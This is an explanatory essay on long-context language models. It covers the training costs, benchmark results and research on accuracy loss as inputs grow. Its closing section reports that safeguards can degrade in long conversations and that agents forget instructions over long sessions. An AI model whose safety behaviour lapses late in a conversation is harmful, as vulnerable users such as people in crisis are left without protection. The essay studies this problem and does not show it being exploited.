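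The sceptics answer that an explanation written by the model is only a better textbook, and that no textbook could make eigenvectors clear within one pass through the layers. This seems too confident, because a good explanation can turn several steps of reasoning into one familiar idea, and the model can try many explanations and keep those that help. But each written token carries much less information than the internal state that produced it, so learning this way could be very inefficient. The sceptics' argument is strongest for entirely new fields of knowledge. Six months in an ordinary job mostly involves new facts and new combinations of familiar skills, which need much less of this kind of learning.

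The experiments on in-context learning don't settle the dispute, because Yadlowsky's and Wang's models had to answer immediately, without writing notes, and nobody had trained them to learn over a long task. If the sceptics are right, adding more long examples won't teach models to learn from a long context, and the remedy is to let them change their parameters as they work. If the sceptics are wrong, training has to cover ways of learning from a long context, which are probably far fewer than the things a model could learn from one.

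## What does it cost to train on long contexts?

Even if a model needs only a few examples of each kind of long task, training on them takes many more resources than training on short ones. The same number of tokens yields fewer long examples, each token takes more computation, good long texts are scarce, and feedback comes slowly when training on long tasks. New designs have greatly reduced the computation. Developers have also extended context windows with surprisingly little data, although the tests they report mostly measure simple skills.

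### Fewer examples

A large token budget makes few sequences when each one is long. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on sequences of 1,048,576 tokens for 2,000 steps, with 48 sequences in each step. This took about 100 billion tokens but made only 96,000 sequences. The same number of tokens would have made 24.6 million sequences of 4,096 tokens each.

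The chip company NVIDIA used fewer still. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes extending the model's context by training on 33 billion tokens, with million-token sequences in 92% of the steps. That comes to about 29,000 long sequences, or 24 in each of those steps.

A training sequence can contain more than one document. *DeepSeek-V4* describes packing documents from different sources into each sequence, with a mask that stops tokens from attending to any document but their own. A million-token sequence may therefore hold one long document or hundreds of short ones, so the training data can contain far fewer long documents than sequences.

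Some developers train on shorter sequences so they can train on more of them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose developers extended its context to 262,144 tokens, then cut the length to 131,072 for the next stage, which taught reasoning. Most of the useful examples still fitted, and the shorter length let the developers train on more examples. This agrees with Henry and colleagues' theorem that extra length eventually stops helping.

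### More computation per token

In a standard model, where each token attends to all the text before it, training takes about

$$6N + 6Ldn$$

operations per token. Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $L$ the number of layers, $d$ the width (how many numbers represent each token) and $n$ the length of the sequence.

The first term covers the work that doesn't depend on context length. Processing a token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes $2N$ operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another $4N$.

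The second term covers attention. In each layer, comparing a token with one earlier token takes about $2d$ operations, and adding that earlier token's value to the weighted average takes another $2d$. A token has $n/2$ tokens before it on average, so attention takes about $2dn$ operations per token in each layer. As before, adjusting the parameters triples the total.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives these costs:

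| Sequence length | Attention, relative to all other computation | Total per token, relative to 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 32,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 128,000 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.4 | 16.3 |

In this model, attention takes more computation than everything else combined once sequences are longer than about 61,000 tokens. A billion tokens would make 250,000 sequences of 4,000 tokens or 1,000 sequences of a million, but the computation needed to train on all the short sequences would be enough for only about 61 of the long ones.

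Long contexts increase training compute by a smaller proportion in wider models, because doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters but only doubles the compute for attention. The increase is proportionally larger in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The AliceAI model has 80 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, and only those count towards $N$.

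Many recent models avoid full attention in most layers. In the AliceAI model, 36 of the 48 layers use linear attention, which stores earlier text in a memory of fixed size, so the compute these layers need per token doesn't grow with length. If three quarters of the layers in the 8-billion-parameter model also used linear attention, attention at a million tokens would take about four times as much compute as everything else, instead of 16 times.

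*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further with sparse attention. In most layers, each token attends to at most 512 selected entries and the 128 most recent tokens. The model still has to search the earlier text for those entries, but it uses a less compute-intensive calculation and shares the results between layers. DeepSeek estimates that writing one token takes only a quarter more computation with a million tokens of context than with 4,000. In the 8-billion-parameter model with full attention, the same increase in context would multiply the computation by about 30. DeepSeek's estimate gives low-precision operations less weight and covers writing text, so the saving in training may be different.

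DeepSeek's training schedules suggest that long sequences have become much more practical to train on. DeepSeek-V4 started with sequences of 4,000 tokens and moved up through 16,000 and 64,000 to a million. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released three months later, started at 64,000 and switched to a million after 34 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens.

Masks between documents also save computation. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models from Swiss universities. With these masks, training at 131,072 tokens took about as much computation as training the previous version at 65,536. But the saving comes from skipping comparisons between unrelated documents, so it is largest when a sequence contains no long documents.

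### Fitting a sequence into memory

Training requires storing intermediate results for every token until the model's parameters have been adjusted. In the 8-billion-parameter example, storing one list of 4,096 16-bit numbers per token in each layer takes about 262 gigabytes in total for a million tokens. Training normally produces several such lists. Developers can save memory by discarding some results and recalculating them later, as DeepSeek does, but this takes more computation.

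They also split each sequence across many chips, which engineers call context parallelism. Most of the calculations treat each token separately, so each chip can work on its own stretch of text. Attention is harder because a token may need keys and values that are on another chip. Zhang (2026), in *The Ultra-Long Context Paradox*, describes several solutions:

- The chips pass blocks of keys and values around a ring.
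- The chips exchange data so that each one handles a few attention heads for the whole sequence.
- Every chip collects a full copy of the keys and values.

NVIDIA split each long Nemotron 3 Ultra sequence into 32 stretches of 32,768 tokens. Smaller projects can struggle at much shorter lengths. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes training on 32,768-token sequences with 512 graphics processors, but the developers got through only about half of their dataset because they ran short of time and money.

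### Scarce material

Zhang puts the average book at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens and the average scientific paper at 5,000 to 15,000. Filling a million-token sequence therefore takes at least ten books or about 70 papers. Code repositories can be longer, but Zhang says they contain few long-range dependencies beyond 512,000 tokens.

Joining unrelated files into one sequence doesn't teach a model to use long contexts. If a sequence contains ten novels by different authors, the first nine barely help the model predict the tenth, so it learns to ignore them. The sequence is a million tokens long, but no useful dependency in it spans more than one novel.

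Xu and colleagues ran short of long documents with images. They wanted the same amount of image data at each stage of context extension, but suitable documents supplied only 79% of it at 32,768 tokens, 47% at 65,536 and 34% at 131,072. They made up the rest from documents of 1,000 to 16,384 tokens. They had enough at 262,144 tokens, so the shortage depended on which lengths were common in their collection as well as on the context length.

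Zhang argues that quality, diversity and length form an "impossible triangle", in which any two are easy to get but all three together are very hard at a million tokens. For example, novels are long and well written but all of one kind, while a varied collection of good texts will be mostly short. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure any of this. The claim is plausible for human-written text, but it may not hold for records of AI agents at work.

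In one of Zhang's examples, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, wrote a compiler in 4.3 hours, using 672 tool calls. The compiler passed all 233 hidden tests. In such a session, a late repair can depend on a decision made hours earlier, a kind of dependency that joined files lack. The supply of session records also grows as more people use agents. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a model whose training data at 262,144 tokens was 15% agent data. But the longest session records tend to be noisy, as the earlier study of terminal agents found.

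Developers can also write questions about long documents, but then most of the tokens the model processes are only context for the answers. Xu and colleagues generated such questions with a program and trained their models only on the answers. In examples 262,144 tokens long, answers made up about 0.05% of the tokens, so the model processed about 2,000 tokens for each one it learned to predict. The smaller model's training included 4.86 billion tokens of these examples, of which only about 2.4 million were answer tokens.

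### Slow feedback

In reinforcement learning, a model may get a single score at the end of each attempt. At 100 tokens per second, a million-token attempt takes nearly three hours. The same number of tokens would be enough for 250 attempts of 4,000 tokens, each with its own score.

The scores may also give the model little to learn from. If a model succeeds at a hard task 1% of the time, there is a 53% chance that all 64 attempts in a batch will fail. If each attempt is a million tokens long, such a batch contains 64 million tokens and no example of what works. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expects such sparse rewards to become more common as tasks get longer. Developers can run more attempts or give credit for partial progress, but partial progress is hard to judge in work such as choosing a research direction.

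Long attempts also slow down research. Epoch AI quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that experiments are much harder to repeat and improve when a model takes three hours to respond. If tasks last weeks, testing a new training method will take at least as long.

Long attempts also complicate training. DeepSeek found that short attempts finish first and fill the early batches, which can teach the model to write too little. It discards some of the attempts that finish early and limits how many from each dataset run at once. It also pauses unfinished attempts while it updates the model, then resumes them with the new parameters. One attempt can therefore contain text from several versions of the model, and DeepSeek excludes the oldest parts from training.

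These efforts seem to help with very long tasks. DeepSeek reports that raising the maximum context to a million tokens during reinforcement learning kept improving results on a demanding command-line benchmark. But other developers have used much shorter inputs at this stage. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes extending a model's context by training at 512,000 tokens and fine-tuning it at 256,000, but using long-context inputs of only up to 32,000 for reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues saw long-context scores improve after reinforcement learning and preference training, although neither stage used long documents. Some of the necessary feedback can therefore come from shorter tasks, which take less compute.

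Human feedback is harder to replace. At 250 words a minute, a person needs 50 hours to read a million tokens. Automatic tests make this reading unnecessary for tasks like writing a compiler, but no similar test exists for a summary of a year's email. A person could check the passages that the summary cites, but would have to read all the email to know whether it left out anything important.

### How little long data has been enough

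Despite these costs, extending a model's context has taken relatively little data. Zhang cites a 2024 study by Fu and colleagues that found 500 million to 5 billion well-chosen tokens were enough to extend a model's context to 128,000 tokens. ProLong reached a context of 512,000 tokens with only 5% of the long-context training tokens Meta used for Llama 3.1. Research projects still work at this scale. For example, *PolicyLong* (2026) describes extending a 3-billion-parameter model's context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens with 4 billion training tokens.

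Larger projects in 2026 did more long-context training, but it was usually only a small share of their pretraining. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the larger extensions, which also added reasoning and agent data. DeepSeek's figure below counts all training after the switch to a million-token context.

| Source | Longest training length | Tokens spent on extension | Share of pretraining |
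|---|---|---|---|
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | 131,072 | 117 billion | 1.1% |
| *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* | 262,144 | 290 billion | 1.6% |
| *No Second Run* | 262,144 | 300 billion | 2.5% |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | 1 million | 900 billion | 7.6% |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 1 million | 11 trillion | 24% |

Many developers lengthen the training sequences in steps, but they divide the training tokens among those steps differently. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes using 1.1 trillion of 1.9 trillion tokens at a length of 32,000 tokens, before moving to 128,000 and 512,000. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using 220 billion tokens at 32,000 and then 140 billion to reach 128,000 and adapt the model to sparse attention. The AliceAI developers found that more training at 32,000 did little for long-context scores, so they used 240 billion of their 290 billion tokens at 262,144.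 NVIDIA went straight from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens with Nemotron 3 Nano and saw no need for intermediate steps.

Only part of these totals is special long-context data. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, that part was 46%, or about 15 billion tokens, and the rest came from the ordinary pretraining mixture.

Some training also goes toward preserving skills on short inputs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that training only on 512,000-token sequences slightly lowered short-context scores, while mixing in 4,000-token sequences improved both short- and long-context scores. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA first trained on 34 billion tokens at a million-token length, then on another 17 billion, alternating between long and short sequences, to repair a small loss in mathematics performance. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes a second stage to recover performance in mathematics,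 coding and reasoning.

### What the small budgets bought

Most of these projects measure success with RULER, a benchmark of artificial retrieval and reasoning tasks. Mellum2's RULER scores came within about one percentage point of their final values after 30 billion of the 117 billion tokens. Different data mixtures gave very similar scores, but adding a collection of long documents that had helped another project lowered scores by two or three points.

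NVIDIA's experience with a later model suggests that a model can easily lose its long-context ability but needs little training to regain it. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the larger model scored 79.9 on RULER at a million tokens after context-extension training on 35 billion tokens. Further training on sequences of 256,000 tokens cut the score to 33.5. Training on another 9 billion tokens at the million-token length, or about 8,600 sequences, raised it to 81.0.

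So few sequences probably didn't teach the model a wide range of new tasks. More likely, they helped it apply skills it already had over greater distances. This small amount of training may be enough for simple retrieval, but it may not be enough for tasks that need new skills. ProLong's long window, for example, did not make it good at finding answers among search passages.

DeepSeek had a much larger budget, but its results don't show whether more training on long contexts would help with harder tasks. On LongBench-V2, a test of questions about long documents, the base version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 45.2, compared with 44.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 51.5 for the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models differ in size, design and data, so we can't isolate the effect of training at a million tokens from these scores.

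### Will training lengths keep growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold per year from mid-2023 to mid-2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 10- to 50-fold. The input length at which the best models still reached 80% accuracy on two benchmarks grew even faster, rising more than 250-fold in nine months.

The second result depends heavily on the difficulty of the tests. In one of them, a model must find a passage in a conversation that also contains similar passages. Epoch AI used the easiest version, with one similar passage. With seven, even the best model scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

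If context windows grew 30-fold a year, a window of a million tokens in mid-2025 would have become 30 million by mid-2026. The 2026 technical reports cited above all stop at about a million. The cost of running the models may be one reason, since Google DeepMind held back a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was expensive to run.

Training a model to learn a job from its context, as Patel and Amodei discussed, would require much longer examples. Epoch AI estimates that a person's reading and thinking at work come to about 100,000 tokens a day, or 35 million a year. A trillion training tokens would make about 28,600 year-long examples. With full attention, the 8-billion-parameter model would use over 570 times as much computation for attention as for everything else. Sparse attention could avoid most of the attention computation, but developers would still have to find thousands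 of good year-long records and wait for each long attempt to finish before scoring it.

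## How much accuracy do models trained on long contexts still lose as the input grows?

Some developers now train models on inputs of a million tokens. The best of these models make few mistakes in simple searches through a text that long, but they still lose accuracy on tasks that require combining many parts of the input. The size of the loss depends on the test, and several well-known tests get harder in other ways as they get longer.

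### What the tests measure

The best-known test is the needle in a haystack, in which a tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. *Context Rot* (2025), a study by Chroma, which builds retrieval tools, includes the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the hidden sentence says that the classmate's best tip was to write every week. The question and the sentence share several words, so a model can find the answer by matching them. Recent models get nearly perfect scores on items like this.

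NoLiMa, a benchmark from 2025, removes the words shared by the question and the sentence that answers it. One of its questions is "Which character has been to Helsinki?", and the sentence that answers it is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." Answering requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. According to Chroma, 72.4% of NoLiMa's items need such outside knowledge. But missing knowledge would lower a model's score at every length, so a score that falls as the input grows still suggests difficulty with long inputs.

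In multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), the model must tell apart nearly identical items in a long conversation. For example, the conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about rivers, and the model has to reproduce the third poem. Searching for matching words would find all eight, so the model must also track their order.

GraphWalks, an OpenAI benchmark, tests whether a model can follow links. The input is a long list of links between codes. In the Parents task, the model lists every code that links directly to a given one. In the breadth-first search (BFS) task, it starts from one code, finds the codes that this one links to, then the codes that those link to, and so on. If $P$ is the share of the model's answers that are right and $R$ is the share of the right answers that it found, the score is

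$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If ten codes are correct and the model lists eight of them plus four wrong ones, $P$ is 67%, $R$ is 80% and the score is 73%.

In a fifth kind of test, the answer depends on facts spread over the whole input. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) builds long inputs from short texts such as phone messages, news headlines and film reviews, each with a date and a user number. A typical question is whether spam messages were more common before a certain date than after it. Deciding whether one message is spam is easy, but the model has to do this for every message and add up the results. The other half of the benchmark uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Its questions include how many times the players rolled dice in an episode, and the correct answers come from counts that fans had already made.

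Context-learning benchmarks such as CL-bench, from 2026, test whether a model can learn something new from the input and apply it. For example, a model might be given the rulebook of an invented card game and the record of a match, and have to decide whether the last move was legal. These tests come closest to having a model learn a job from its context, but they are also the hardest to compare across lengths, because a longer rulebook usually contains more rules.

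### Scores in 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives GraphWalks scores at two input lengths. The BFS scores below come from Agentpedia's summary of the card, except those for the earlier Mythos Preview, which come from a reader's list in the Hacker News discussion of the *System Card*.

| Model | BFS at 256,000 tokens | BFS at 1 million tokens |
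|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 74.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

When the input became four times as long, Mythos 5 lost 11.7 points and Opus 4.8 lost 17.8. Both models' shortfall from a perfect score grew by a factor of about 2.3, from 8.9 to 20.6 points for Mythos 5 and from 14.1 to 31.9 for Opus 4.8. With only two models, the similarity may be a coincidence.

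On the Parents task, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. Parents and BFS both involve searching the whole list, so a million tokens of input doesn't by itself stop the model from searching accurately. The 18-point difference between the two tasks probably comes from the extra steps in BFS, where missing one link can make the model miss everything beyond it. Chroma points out that longer GraphWalks inputs contain larger graphs, which are harder to search. Some of the loss between 256,000 and a million tokens may therefore come from the larger graphs rather than from trouble handling long inputs.

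Anthropic has since changed how it reports long-context ability. The long-context section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, contains a single test, ProgramBench. The model receives a compiled program and its documentation, and must write new code that behaves the same way, without using the internet. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5.

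ProgramBench is closer to what people use long contexts for, and some of Fable 5.1's sessions filled the whole million-token window. But one overall score doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses as sessions get longer. Even separate scores for short and long sessions would be hard to interpret, because larger programs probably take longer sessions and are harder to rebuild.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has the same million-token window, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis ranks it first on an index that combines nine evaluations, none of them described as a long-context test. The ranking therefore doesn't separately measure how a model's accuracy changes between 10,000 tokens and a million.

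### Adding up the whole input

Bertsch and colleagues measured larger losses in 2025, and at much shorter lengths. They tested models with context windows of at least 200,000 tokens on the OOLONG questions about short texts:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| o3 | 86.8 | 63.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
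| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest score of the four models at 8,000 tokens and the highest at 128,000, so scores on short inputs predicted scores on long ones poorly. Gemini's score is misleadingly low because the model often reasoned past its output limit, and Google's interface then returned nothing, which counted as zero. On the *Critical Role* transcripts, where this didn't happen, Gemini did best. It scored 60.1 on single episodes of about 55,000 tokens and 47.9 on three episodes totaling about 175,000. Over the same increase in length, GPT-5 fell from 58.7 to 36.5.

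The scoring rule also makes long inputs look worse. If the right answer is a number and the model's answer is off by $d$, the model gets $0.75^d$ of a point. If a short input contains 80 spam messages and the model counts 79, it earns 0.75. If an input 16 times as long contains 1,280 and the model misses the same proportion, it counts 1,264 and earns only 0.01. Only some of the questions require a number, so this can't account for the whole decline.

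Most of the decline on longer inputs must come from errors in finding and counting the relevant messages, rather than from misreading individual ones. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by writing the correct label next to each message, so that GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano only had to find the relevant messages and count them. The models' scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, but the gain wasn't consistently larger for longer inputs, as it would be if misreading caused most of the decline.

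More reasoning helped GPT-5-nano on shorter inputs but made little difference above 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, scored below random guessing at every length. It tended to write out a label for every message before working out which ones mattered, and in 60% of 2,400 sampled attempts it never gave an answer. Better reading of long inputs wouldn't fix this, because the model failed to plan within an output limit.

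### The same task with more text

To measure the effect of input length alone, researchers have to keep the task the same and add only irrelevant text. Chroma did this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3.

In the main experiment, the researchers wrote two questions and eight alternative sentences to hide for each. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to get sentences that ranged from close matches with the question to loose ones. They hid each sentence at 11 positions in essays or scientific papers, using eight input lengths. In short inputs, the better models found even the loosely matching sentences. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster for the loose matches. The question and answer stayed the same, so a harder question can't explain the drop. The position of the sentence made no notable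 difference, although earlier studies had found that models make less use of the middle of a long prompt.

The researchers also added distractors, sentences that resemble the right one but don't answer the question. One gave a tip from a college professor, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and both drops grew as the input got longer. Claude models often responded that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models were more likely to give a wrong answer confidently.

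In a third comparison, the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order, and all 18 models did better than with the original text. Shuffled essays look much less like training text than ordinary essays do, so unfamiliar-looking text can't explain the lower accuracy here. A coherent argument may attract more of the model's attention than a jumble of sentences. Training could still have a subtler gap if it rarely requires models to find something far back in a long text.

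Chroma also tested models on a more realistic task, with 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. One version of each prompt held the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and the other held only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting models reason first improved results on both versions but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 had to count the days between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. Its answer was that the history didn't give the dates, although the history did include them. The full histories also contained some misleading passages, so the two versions differed in more than length.

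In the simplest task, the models had to repeat a word such as "apple" between 25 and 10,000 times, with one different word, such as "apples", at a set position. All the models got worse as the sequence grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced strings of nonsense, and Qwen3-8B once wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. The score divides the number of errors by the length of the sequence, so a constant rate of small slips wouldn't make it fall as the sequence grew. But one serious failure, such as losing count and repeating the word until the output limit, can ruin everything after it, and a longer sequence gives the model more chances to fail like this.

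These results apply to the models of mid-2025. Chroma has a commercial interest in the finding, since its customers use retrieval tools to avoid putting everything into the context, but it published its code so that others could check. The Qwen results are weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers used YaRN to extend those models' context windows from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens.

### Length without distraction

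Even irrelevant added text may still distract a model. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) removed this distraction step by step. They took short problems and put the facts at the start, the question at the end, and unrelated essays between them.

The experiments used four tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), writing short programs (HumanEval), and VarSum, an easy exercise created for the study. In VarSum, the model sees the values of 50 variables and has to add up three of them. In a separate test, the model had to recite the facts and the question word for word, to check that it could still find them.

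Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on VarSum fell from 96% to below 40% with about 7,000 tokens of input, while its success at reciting the problem fell by only 8%. At 30,000 tokens, it could recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as without the added text, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%. Recitation is a little easier than it looks as a test of retrieval, because the request tells the model exactly what to look for, whereas a model solving a problem has to find the facts without that instruction. Accuracy recovered substantially when a model first copied out the relevant facts and then answered from the copy alone.

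Next, the researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces. Most scores improved, which shows that the essays had been distracting the models. But with 30,000 spaces, Llama still lost 48% on VarSum, and Mistral-7B lost 30% on the mathematics problems. When the researchers moved the spaces to the start, so that the facts came right before the question, Llama still lost up to 20% and Mistral up to 17%. The facts were then as close to the question as in the short version, so the extra tokens themselves must lower accuracy, perhaps by diluting attention.

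In the last version, they blocked the models from attending to the filler. The models could use only the facts and the question, as in the short version, but the position numbers still jumped by 30,000 between the two.

| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap of 30,000 | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, gap of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
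| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Neither dilution nor distraction can explain these losses, because the filler received no attention and only the distance had changed. That distance was well within Llama's 128,000-token window and just within Mistral's 32,000, so it was not unfamiliar to the position encoding. Du, Tian and colleagues connect the losses to earlier work, which found that training gives models far more practice at some distances than at others.

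However, this version is also the least familiar input, because no training text skips 30,000 positions and then continues. Llama lost 50 points on HumanEval with the gap but only about 19 with actual spaces, although the distance was the same. One possible reason is that tokens between the facts and the question normally help relay information, by taking it from the facts in one layer and passing it on in the next. With the filler blocked, the question's tokens have to attend directly to the facts across the whole distance.

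The researchers also tested three commercial models with blank spaces, and most of the losses were much smaller. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on the mathematics problems, 3.1 on programming, 1.0 on MMLU and nothing on VarSum. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on programming, gained 6.2 on mathematics and kept a perfect score on VarSum, so its average hardly changed. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU but only 6.0 on mathematics. Its MMLU loss is so much larger than the others that something other than length, such as answers in an unusable format, may have caused it.

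The paper's title is therefore better supported for small models than for large ones. Blocking the filler requires access to a model's internals, so the cleanest version of the experiment covers only two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. I expect blank filler to do little harm at 30,000 tokens in the strongest models of late 2026, but I am much less confident that this holds at a million tokens.

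### When longer inputs help

On some tasks, accuracy rises as the input grows. An earlier study led by Amanda Bertsch, *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2025), gave models labelled examples of a classification task in the prompt and asked them to label a new one. On many datasets with a large number of possible labels, accuracy kept rising up to thousands of examples. The order of the examples also mattered less as their number grew, although grouping them by label hurt performance.

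Accuracy didn't peak early and then fall, as it should have if length always did serious harm. But every added example in this test may be useful, whereas Chroma's added text never was, so the benefit of the extra information could be hiding a smaller harm from the extra length. De Wynter's tests don't contradict this result because they stopped at about 100 examples.

In the earlier of the two studies that Bertsch led, models got better at labelling a new text as the list of labelled examples grew. But in OOLONG, when the researchers supplied the labels for a similar list, models got worse at counting them as the list grew longer. To label a new text, a model can rely on a few similar examples, which a longer list is more likely to contain, whereas counting requires every item. The earlier study also found that the gains did not come from processing all the examples together, which fits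 this explanation. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models.

### Three explanations for the losses

Models may lose accuracy on longer inputs because those inputs pose harder problems, contain more distractors or differ more from what the models saw in training. These explanations can all be true at once, but each predicts a different result when researchers change one factor at a time.

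Accuracy can fall sharply when a longer input makes a task take more steps, even if the model handles every part of a long input as well as every part of a short one. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but 1,600 steps only 20% of the time. This probably explains part of the decline on GraphWalks and OOLONG, where longer inputs require more steps. It isn't the whole explanation, at least for models from 2025, because in Chroma's experiments their accuracy also fell when the task stayed the same and only irrelevant text was added.

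Blank filler contains no distractors, so distraction can't explain any accuracy lost when it is added. Du and Tian found that it still made small models less accurate, though less so than essays did. It had little effect on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Distraction and harder problems may therefore account for most of the loss at moderate lengths in the strongest models.

Testing whether training data explains the losses requires a different kind of experiment, because Chroma, like Du and Tian, tested finished models and could not change how developers had trained them. A researcher would train three copies of one model on the same total number of tokens. The first would be trained on a task with inputs of 128,000 tokens, the second on the same task with only shorter inputs, and the third on a different task with inputs of 128,000 tokens. The researcher would then test all three on the same tasks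 at every length. If a lack of suitable training causes the losses, the first copy should lose much less accuracy than the other two. If it loses about as much, the problem lies in the task or in the model's design. The third copy's results would show whether training at a given length is enough, or whether the model needs training at that length on each kind of task.

Two results described earlier cover parts of this experiment. NVIDIA's larger Nemotron 3.5 model lost more than half of its million-token RULER score after further training on shorter sequences, then regained it with a little more training at a million tokens. The test stayed the same, so harder problems or distractors can't explain the drop or the recovery. Recent training at the full length therefore matters a great deal. But the score was still 19 points short of perfect after that training, and the cause of the remaining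 loss is unknown.

*No More Free Lunch* tested models trained only on shorter tasks, and they lost most of their performance on complex tasks at 128,000 tokens. Comparing them with models trained on the same complex tasks at that length would show how much of the loss comes from the lack of such training. Few long examples of complex tasks exist, so a developer would probably have to generate the training data.

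## Do instructions, character and safety training hold over long conversations?

Developers train language models to follow instructions, act as helpful assistants and respond carefully when a user may be in danger. If most of the training examples are short exchanges, this behavior may not carry over to long ones. For instance, if no example went beyond 20 messages, a model that behaved well for 20 messages and badly afterwards would fit every example. The same model might still find any fact in a long conversation, because other training taught it to search long texts.

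### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT may point a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI published no failure rates and did not explain the cause.

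Long conversations would go wrong more often than short ones even if a model's behavior never changed, because small risks add up, as they do over the steps of a long task. A model with a constant 1% chance of mishandling each sensitive message will fail at least once in 63% of conversations that contain 100 of them. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the model becomes more likely to mishandle a message as the conversation goes on. To test that, researchers would need to measure the failure rate at each point in the conversation, as position-wise perplexity measures how well a model predicts text at each position.

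Sensitive messages can also be harder to judge late in a conversation. A remark that looks harmless alone may be alarming given what the user wrote an hour earlier, so the model has to combine distant parts of the text. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to help the model detect risk that emerges gradually from subtle signs.

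OpenAI has reported that an updated version of GPT-5 is more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to the technology news site The Decoder. To show how much reliability falls with length, OpenAI would also need to test the same model on similar short conversations.

AI agents provide more direct evidence about training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that works on its own for long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model kept behaving as intended for longer. The training-data explanation predicts this result, but OpenAI gave no numbers.

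A model that breaks an instruction may have lost track of it, or may still be able to recite it but fail to act on it. In Du and Tian's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B could recite problems that it could no longer solve. Developers could distinguish these cases by asking the model to repeat its instructions afterwards.

### Tasks spread over several messages

Models also do worse when a user explains a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, school mathematics and summarising documents. The researchers tested 15 models ten times on each instruction in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

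In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long it takes until he has 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then will say three hours and later have to abandon that answer.

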